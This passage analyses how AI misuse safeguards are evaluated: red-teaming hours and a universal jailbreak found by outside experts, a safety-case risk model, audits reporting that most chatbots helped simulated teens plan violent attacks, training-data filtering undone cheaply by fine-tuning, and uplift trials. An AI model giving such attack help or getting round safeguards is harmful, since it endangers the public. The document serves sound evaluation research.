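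Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But this result depends on who does the testing. The paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

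Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. Counting blocked and unblocked requests doesn't measure this part of the protection.

### From testers' hours to a claim about risk

A filter that takes thirty hours to bypass would deter a bored teenager, but perhaps not someone prepared to spend six months working on a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised this difficulty in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, noting that developers need a way to get from test results to a decision about release. One proposal is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer splits the main claim into smaller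 ones and gives evidence for each.

The institute had already set out five steps in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies them to an imaginary developer. The developer first describes who might misuse the model and how, and then describes the safeguards against this misuse. The third and fourth steps cover testing before and after release, and a plan for responding to the results. In the fifth, the developer argues from this evidence that the risk stays below a stated threshold.

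For the tests, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps someone would take to cause harm, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Their results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the testers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

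Clymer and colleagues then convert hours into risk. Let a be the number of serious attempts at misuse per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time t that people are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after that time. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once with the guarded assistant and once without any release of that assistant, and the difference is the uplift, the risk that the release adds. Safeguards enter the model only as lost time. If a person makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

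p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The person reaches the same chance of success as with an unguarded assistant, but E(r) days later.

Suppose, in a simplified case with invented numbers, that 100 novices a year attempt some large-scale harm, and each has a 5% chance of success if they keep at it long enough. They need 100 days without the assistant and 20 days with an unguarded one. Testers needed 40 days to get the same requests past the safeguards, so novices using the guarded assistant need 60 days in total. If 50 of the novices would last 20 days, 10 would last 60 and 4 would last 100, the expected successes per year are 2.5 with the unguarded assistant, 0.5 with the guarded one and 0.2 with neither. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift, the expected successes added by the assistant, from 2.3 a year to 0.3.

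Only the 40 days came from a test of the safeguards. If 20 novices would last 60 days instead of 10, the uplift is 0.8, nearly three times as large, with the same test results. In the safety case, experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage per success, people's patience and their chance of success without the assistant. They also estimate the success rate with an unguarded assistant and the number of requests a day, though for these they can draw on tests of what the model can do. Even the evasion time is partly a judgement, because the developer extrapolates beyond the hours that testers worked and experts adjust for illegal tactics that testers can't try.

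Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and suggest choosing pessimistic values, but they also warn that a developer who is pessimistic about everything will "cry wolf". I would rely on the model more for finding which guess matters than for its figures, which is partly how they use it. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak becomes public and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who promises to fix problems within a month has time to act, but the same promise would be worthless if the route to harm were fast enough.

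The model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded assistant, but take longer. It assumes that none of them give up and try a competitor's assistant. If the experts count competitors' badly guarded assistants in the risk that exists without the release, the uplift looks smaller, as it does with marginal risk.

### Audits with simulated users

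Outsiders usually can't see a company's logs or switch its filter off, but they can open an account and test the chatbot with their own questions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to run such a test in November and December 2025, and published the results as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations, on ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site on children's online safety, adds that the accounts were in the United States and Ireland, and that the chatbots' help included school maps and information on where to buy weapons.

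Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Claude was the most cautious of the ten, and Greenberg's *8 Out of 10 AI Chatbots Can Assist in Planning Violent Attacks* reported that it refused 68% of requests, which means it did not refuse about a third.

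Gizmodo found the results alarming but "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". Eighteen scenarios are few, and several answers within one conversation are not independent. If we count each scenario once, a chatbot that helped in nine of the 18 has a 95% confidence interval for its rate of helping of about 26% to 74%. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too wide to be chance, but the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI could be. The figures also go out of date quickly. Meta told the Irish Examiner that it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified". Outsiders can check such a claim only by testing again, as reporters did with xAI's chatbot Grok.

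An audit also has to specify whether it tests a model's safety training, the filters a company adds around the model, or both. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) made this distinction in an audit of four chatbots against the harms listed in Canada's Bill C-34. It tested both the consumer app and the version that other software companies connect to, which can have fewer filters. If the app refuses a request that the other version answers, the added filters are a likely reason, and auditors can make this comparison without the company's help.

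Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, tried to measure what changed after OpenAI announced a set of protections for teenage users on 18 August 2026. Testers for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) ran a large set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, more than 4,000 in all. Three child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor.

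| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, a fall of ten points is somewhat more than chance would usually produce, but a fall of three is not. Large changes on individual topics also partly cancel out in the averages. The share of responses with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use.

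Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the before-and-after difference can't show whether the new protections made ChatGPT less safe in a crisis. The testers could have partly separated the two possible causes by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods, since the teen settings would not have applied there. If ChatGPT had also suggested hotlines less often on adult accounts, that would have pointed to a change in the model.

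The testers also checked whether OpenAI warns parents, as it had promised to do in certain high-risk situations. They linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. After reviewing the draft, OpenAI said that alerts can arrive only once accounts have been linked for about three hours. Only some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so the rule explains only part of the result. In a separate test, the testers used accounts registered to adults but said they were 13. OpenAI never moved these accounts to the teen settings, even after about 1,000 prompts over seven days.

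In process-tracing terms, the alerts failed a hoop test, because parents can't act on alerts they never get. Even if every alert had arrived within a minute, we still wouldn't know whether parents read them, what they did next, or whether some teenagers would have stopped confiding in anyone.

Neither audit can measure how much harm followed, because the users were researchers. The audits show what a person could get by asking in a certain way, but not how many real 13-year-olds ask a chatbot to help with a shooting, how many of those mean it, or whether the answer helps them more than a search engine would. Researchers test that last question with randomised uplift trials, which give an AI system to some people and not others. The teen results also don't show whether teenagers were better off. Responses after the launch named fewer hotlines and recommended trusted adults more often, and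 which is better for a teenager in distress depends on whether she would rather call a hotline or talk to an adult she trusts.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

Suppose 10,000 people each try once to get a harmful output from a website, and all would succeed without a filter. The filter blocks 90% of them (9,000). Of those blocked, 60% (5,400) try another service, and 80% of these (4,320) succeed there. The filter has therefore reduced harmful outputs by 9,000 on its own website, but by only 4,680, or 47%, across all services.

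Let b be the share of attempts that the filter blocks, s the share of blocked users who try elsewhere (not the sharing probability, which had the same letter in the earlier formula for harm), and q the share of those who succeed. The proportional fall in harmful outputs is

b(1 − sq)

With the numbers above, this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.468. Other values give quite different results.

| Blocked (b) | Try elsewhere (s) | Succeed there (q) | Fall in harmful outputs |
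|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 80% | 47% |
| 99% | 60% | 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 30% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 79% |
| 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Improving the filter from 90% to 99% eliminates nine tenths of the remaining leaks, which would be impressive in a red-teaming paper, but total harmful outputs fall by only five more percentage points. A filter that blocks 60% does more good than the 90% filter if its users are less inclined to look elsewhere. Near the starting values, a ten-point change in s moves the result by about seven points, and the same change in b moves it by about five.

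If users can try again, b has to be the share of people who never succeed, not the share of requests blocked. The formula omits people who never ask because they expect a refusal. It also assumes that people who move produce as much as they would have on the original website. If each successful mover instead produces m times as much, the fall becomes b(1 − sqm). With s at 60% and q at 80%, harmful outputs rise once m exceeds about 2.1.

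Filter tests estimate b, and audits of competing services give some idea of q. In the *Killer Apps* test, a would-be attacker whom Claude refused could have turned to nine other chatbots, eight of which usually helped. For weapons questions that only the most advanced models can answer, q may be low today and rise as competitors catch up. If q rose from 20% to 80% while b stayed at 90% and s at 60%, the filter's effect would shrink from 79% to 47%, even though red-teamers would report the same results.

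None of these tests measured s, the share of blocked users who try elsewhere. A developer can see that someone left after a refusal, but not whether they gave up or tried another website. Researchers have measured this kind of displacement between online forums after one closed, but people who lose a forum may behave differently from people who get a refusal from a chatbot. With b at 90% and q at 80%, the fall in harmful outputs could be anywhere from 18%, if every blocked user tries elsewhere, to 90%, if none does.

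## Release policies judged by the record of past releases

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers and remove its content filter. The main safety measure is then the release policy, the developer's decision about who gets the model, in what form, when and with what restrictions. An open release reaches everyone at once and leaves no group without access for comparison, so researchers have mostly judged release policies by tracing what people did with earlier models.

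In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) judge release policies by the record of past releases, focusing on fake sexual images and videos of real people. They argue that a few choices by developers, and by the websites that distribute models, strongly affect how much abuse follows. They set out a causal chain and look for evidence of its links, as in a theory-based evaluation, though they don't call their study one.

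### From training data to abuse

The chain begins when a developer trains an image or video model on web material that includes pornography, and publishes the weights with a removable safety filter. Other people fine-tune the model (train it a little further on pictures they choose) until it produces explicit images reliably or reproduces a particular person's face. They upload these variants to distribution sites, mainly Civitai and Hugging Face. Some users download the variants, while others use "nudifying" apps that run on them. Finally, someone makes a picture of a real person and shares it.

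If this theory is right, developers can reduce abuse by removing explicit material from the training data, keeping the weights private, or building in safeguards that are hard to undo. Models whose developers took such steps should then be abused less than otherwise similar models.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

The main comparison is between two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as an online service. It had filtered explicit images out of the training data, and it screened requests and finished images, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights. The model had been trained on LAION-5B, a collection of web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The company added a licence and a filter for explicit images, but it couldn't enforce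 the licence, and users could easily switch off the filter.

Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, communities had formed around using it to make sexual images of real people. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of specific people on a large scale, although researchers did get it to produce some explicit images despite its safeguards.

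This contrast makes it unlikely that abuse rose simply because image generators became good enough, because DALL-E 2 could already produce near-photographic images four months before Stable Diffusion came out. But the releases differed in their weights, training data, filters and account checks, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Abuse of DALL-E 2 would also have been harder to see, because the evidence would mostly be in OpenAI's private logs, whereas anyone can search Civitai for variants of Stable Diffusion.

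A later case suggests that closed weights alone are not enough. xAI kept the weights of its generator Grok Imagine private but deliberately allowed explicit videos. In late December 2025, users began using Grok's image-editing feature on photographs of real people, and it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Still, xAI could change the feature afterwards, an option Stability AI did not have for the copies of its model on people's own computers.

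### Three open releases from one company

Stability AI's later models allow a closer comparison because they come from the same developer and also have open weights. In November 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0, having filtered adult content from the model's training data. SDXL followed in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit variants of each generation and explicit images made with them.

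| Model | Explicit material in training data | Explicit variants | Explicit variants per non-explicit one | Search hits for explicit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 | At least 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

The first generation has about 200 times as many explicit variants as the second, but the ratios in the table imply that it also has about 81 times as many non-explicit variants (roughly 75,700 compared with 930). Much of the gap in explicit variants could therefore exist because few people used Stable Diffusion 2 for anything. If its unpopularity had nothing to do with the filtering, the filtering reduced explicit variants by a factor of only about two and a half.

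The filtering may also have made the model unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make explicit content. If those users left and the people who build tools for them followed, the lost popularity is part of the filtering's effect and we shouldn't subtract it. But another user also complained that the model was poor at celebrities and artists' styles. We can't tell from a few posts how many people left for each reason, so the counts are compatible with a reduction anywhere between 2.5-fold and 200-fold.

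Explicit use fell when Stability AI filtered its training data and rose again with SDXL, when the company apparently stopped filtering. The rise strengthens the case that filtering reduced explicit use only if other evidence shows that the company stopped. Stability AI did not say what explicit material SDXL's training data contained, and if researchers infer a change in the data from the rise in explicit images, they can't also use the rise to show what the change did.

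Even a 200-fold reduction for one model may have prevented very little harm. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 could keep using Stable Diffusion 1, which was still free to download. In the formula for displacement, b(1 − sq), the chance q of succeeding elsewhere was close to 1, so the reduction in harm depended almost entirely on how many people didn't look elsewhere.

### Counting explicit uses of video models

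Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in video generators. They selected ten families of open-weight models, released since 2024, that had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They examined over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most had no usable counts. They settled on six Reddit forums (three for explicit content and three for other material), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's material to evade moderation.

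They divided each family's share of the explicit search hits by its share of the other hits. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in explicit content than in other content. Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08% of the explicit hits on Reddit and 15.79% of the others, a ratio of 2.54.

| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
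|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No count |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No count |

The ratio rules out the simplest version of the popularity explanation, that people use a model for explicit videos because they use it for everything. Subtler versions remain possible. For example, Wan may be better at generating realistic people or easier to run on a home computer, and either could attract makers of explicit videos more than other users.

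Wan's ratio of 1.04 for Civitai videos is close to 1 partly because it could not have exceeded 1.10. Wan produced 90.62% of the non-explicit videos in the count, so the ratio would have been only 1.10 even if Wan had produced all the explicit ones. Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. Wan produced 94.08% of the explicit videos, or 15.9 for each one from another model, compared with 9.7 among the non-explicit ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. The same calculation gives 3.6 for Reddit and 2.3 for variants, so Wan is over-represented in all three counts, though to quite different degrees.

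The evidence is much weaker for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Kamachee and colleagues list both among the models that people use disproportionately for explicit content, but each exceeds 1 in only one of the three counts. If they had chosen a different website, they could have found that people use either model unusually little for explicit content.

Some of this variation probably comes from the searches. A Reddit hit only shows that a post mentioned a model, and the post could be a complaint that the model refuses to make explicit videos. The search terms included "mochi", which is also a rice cake, and "cosmos", so some innocent posts may have been unrelated to the models. A footnote also gives lower Reddit ratios than the main results, 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion, with no explanation for the difference.

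A larger problem is that the study uses explicit content as a proxy for abuse. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not search for non-consensual images, so they count a video of an invented adult the same as one of a real classmate. They assume that models popular for explicit content are also popular for abuse. That may not hold for Grok. In their data, its ratio on Reddit was 0.58 in November 2025, well below 1, but within weeks people were using it on photographs of real people on a very large scale.

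The video counts also provide little evidence about whether safeguards work, because hardly any developer disclosed its safeguards. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering explicit training data. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had filtered their data. CogVideoX has low ratios, as the theory predicts, but Mochi 1 has lower ones and its developer reported no safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly analyse how safeguards relate to harm. Readers can use the counts to identify models that deserve attention, above all Wan, but not to estimate how much abuse Alibaba would have prevented with a different release policy.

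### Marginal risk

To estimate how much harm a release added, an evaluator would have to decide what people would have used instead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing marginal risk against a baseline of closed models and older technologies such as web search.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. Analysts specify the threat, assess the risk that exists without open models, and assess the existing defences. They then present evidence of the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and fake intimate images,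 and found that most past studies did not assess marginal risk clearly. They think researchers disagreed so much because different studies had covered different steps.

Without Stable Diffusion 1, people could still have made fake nudes with older tools. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes open face-swapping models that have circulated since 2017 and now support nearly 200 "nudifying" programs. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year made such pictures with the old tools, and after the release 5,000 use the new model while 200 stay with the old ones. The release has then increased the number of people making these pictures by 4,200, but counting only the new model's users would put the increase at 5,000.

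The 800 who switched may also do more damage than before because their pictures look more real, though it is unclear how much more. Ding and Suresh point out that the old tools often produce obvious fakes, some of them labelled as fake, and that the women in them still suffer psychological harm, lose their reputations and withdraw from the internet.

Stable Diffusion 1 was already part of the baseline when SDXL came out, so many of SDXL's explicit variants probably replaced ones that people would otherwise have made for the older model. Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards are pointless now that unsafe models are available. They note that a substantial fraction of the perpetrators are teenagers, many with little technical skill, and compare them with casual users of pirated films and music. According to research they cite, legal sales rise by 11–14%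 when search engines remove links to pirated copies, even though determined users can still find them.

The comparison supports the claim that small obstacles change behaviour, but it probably overstates what one careful developer can achieve. A search engine makes all the pirate sites harder to find, whereas a developer who filters a new model does not affect the old ones. Distribution sites can do more, though users can get around them too. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Researchers can study the effects of closing a website, as they did when the deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down, but they cannot do the same for a published model because nobody can withdraw it.

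### The staged release of GPT-2

Because open release is irreversible, OpenAI tried releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

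OpenAI reasoned that a delay would give researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company did during the nine months. It published samples of the models' writing so that others could build detectors, gave four research institutions early access, and monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse on public forums and no sign that these people had the skill to carry out their ideas. The discussion had declined by May.

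The fact that OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2 is weak evidence that the delay reduced harm. It would have found the same thing if the staging had worked, if GPT-2 had never been dangerous, or if the dangerous users had stayed off public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility and note that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe. The monitoring gave OpenAI some reason to think that unskilled users posed less of an immediate threat than it had feared, but it couldn't show what those users would have done if the full model had been released in February.

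Other people also limited how long a delay could last. A student in Munich planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version. The counterfactual to a release is therefore often someone else releasing a similar model a few months later.

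Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treated the episode as an attempt to buy time and recommended staged release as a chance for independent audits. It warned that testers may not discover every way people will use a model. It also proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

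### Filtering the training data

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The Stable Diffusion comparison could not isolate the effect of doing this, but researchers can test it experimentally by training two models that differ only in their data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text and others on a version of it without documents related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. They used the same design and the same amount of training text for every model.

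The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects close to dangerous ones. A model could score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers discarded the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

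The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant scientific papers for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, or word fragments. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

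These results are impressive compared with other safeguards, but undoing the filtering still costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. The filtering worked, and worked better in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 in computing, even in the largest model. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

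That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that 10,000 steps is not very much, and they expected good data to be the main obstacle. The harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so for them the obstacle largely disappears. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to find the removed material elsewhere, which differs between subjects and which a developer can't control.

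Attackers may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A person who can find the right paper could therefore ask a filtered model to explain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks data filtering among the strongest defences for open models, but for this reason recommends combining it with others. It adds that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities.

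The experimental results are worse for image generators. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data, so that a model could not combine them with adult content. They used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The best automatic detector found only 94% of the children, and users needed at most 12 attempts to get the target picture from a filtered model. After filtered models had some fine-tuning, users needed about as few attempts with them as with unfiltered ones. Creţu and colleagues concluded that such filtering gives closed models limited protection and open models none.

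People made only 186 explicit variants of Stable Diffusion 2, even though fine-tuning appears to undo its filtering easily, probably because they could still use Stable Diffusion 1. The low count therefore doesn't show that filtering would have remained effective if every developer had used it. Someone would then have had a strong reason to fine-tune a filtered model, and only one person would have had to do it. If that person spent $80 and 10,000 people downloaded the result, removing the safeguard would have cost less than a cent per download.

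## Randomised experiments

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference had kept abuse of DALL-E 2 low. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this problem by training models that differed only in their data. Researchers can't find groups of people who differ in only one way, but a developer can randomly choose which users get a content filter. With enough users, the two groups, called arms, will be similar in every other respect.

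On average, random assignment balances even traits that nobody measured, such as how much a user resents his former partner. The groups in any one trial still differ somewhat by chance, but researchers can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be.

Randomised experiments need a control arm partly because people change during a study for reasons unrelated to the treatment. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week became less lonely, but loneliness also fell in the control condition. Without that condition, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole change.

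HM Treasury sets four conditions for a randomised trial. The groups must be large enough, random assignment must be part of the measure's design before the measure starts, the measure must not affect the control group, and withholding it must be ethical. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on whether researchers randomise who gets access to a model, which of its users get a safety measure, or which steps are checked when an AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions.

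### Access to a model

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a working laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together imitate how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a common laboratory virus that is not dangerous. Random assignment gave 77 of them the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 only the internet. Neither group received instructions, and participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work out what to do. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

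Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

Other results in the trial favour the models slightly. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They added this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the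 preregistered comparison.

One comparison did reach statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with language models successfully grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. But people decided whether to keep attending after they had been randomly assigned to a group. If having a model led some discouraged novices to keep coming, or led others to quit, the regular attenders in the two groups are no longer comparable.

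Language models made a much bigger difference to biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with language models. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with language models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order.

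The two results are compatible, because a novice can know the correct procedure and still make mistakes that kill the cells. In the laboratory trial, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. An evaluator who used written answers as a proxy for laboratory performance would probably overestimate the uplift.

### From uplift to the value of a filter

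Neither trial measured what a filter does. Let p(I) be a novice's chance of success with the internet alone, p(L) the chance with an unguarded language model, and p(F) the chance with a filtered one. Access to the unguarded model adds p(L) − p(I), and the filter averts p(L) − p(F). If the filter can only take away the model's help, p(F) is never below p(I), and therefore

p(L) − p(F) ≤ p(L) − p(I)

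A filter can't prevent more successes than access to the models adds. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial provides an estimate of this maximum. Of every 100 novices, 6.6 finished the core tasks with the internet alone. If language models multiply that rate by 1.32, to 8.7, a perfect filter would prevent about two successes per 100 novices. At the top of the interval (2.35 times), it would prevent about nine. At the bottom (0.69 times), the models hinder novices, so a filter that kept novices from using them would add about two successes.

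A real filter achieves an unknown fraction of the maximum, depending on how many requests it blocks, how long people persist and whether they can turn to another model. Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants who used the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers concluded that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. They may be right, but their study had no arm with the safeguards off, and participants might not have noticed when a safeguard made an answer vaguer. The laboratory trial compared p(L) with p(I), and the computer study compared p(F) with p(I). To measure the filter's effect, researchers need p(L) and p(F) from the same tasks and the same kind of people.

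Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study test people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The AI-only condition shows whether participants are just passing on the model's answers. Researchers could measure a filter's effect by adding a fourth condition, people with a filtered AI system, and comparing their results with those of people using the unfiltered system.

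The maximum has exceptions. Zhang and colleagues observed that a plausible but wrong answer often hinders people more than a refusal, because a refusal tells them to look elsewhere. A safeguard that misled people could therefore push p(F) below p(I). A filter might also discourage people from starting at all, but researchers can't measure this in a trial that pays participants to turn up.

A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a dangerous effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a fivefold rise. To claim safety, researchers should also show that the plausible effects all lie below such a limit. By that standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than it first appears, because its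 intervals end at 2.62 and so exclude a fivefold rise. They don't exclude a doubling, and deciding whether a doubling would be acceptable requires a judgement about the harm.

The result will also soon be out of date, because it concerns models from mid-2025. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting the uplift of newer models from their scores on standard tests, and repeating the human trial only when the forecast is worrying. But Hong and colleagues found that models with strong test scores had not helped people much in the laboratory, so forecasters would first need several laboratory trials to learn how test scores relate to uplift.

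### Varying how a chatbot behaves

Researchers can run randomised trials even on harms that develop over weeks and in private, such as loneliness and emotional dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine conditions. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

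People who chatted longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent. But the researchers did not randomise how long people chatted, so the finding doesn't show that chatting causes loneliness. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who chatted for the same amount of time. But the engaging voice also made people chat longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is therefore typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the text group. By holding chatting time constant, the researchers compared different kinds of people and lost some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. Only a comparison of everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned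 to text keeps that protection in full.

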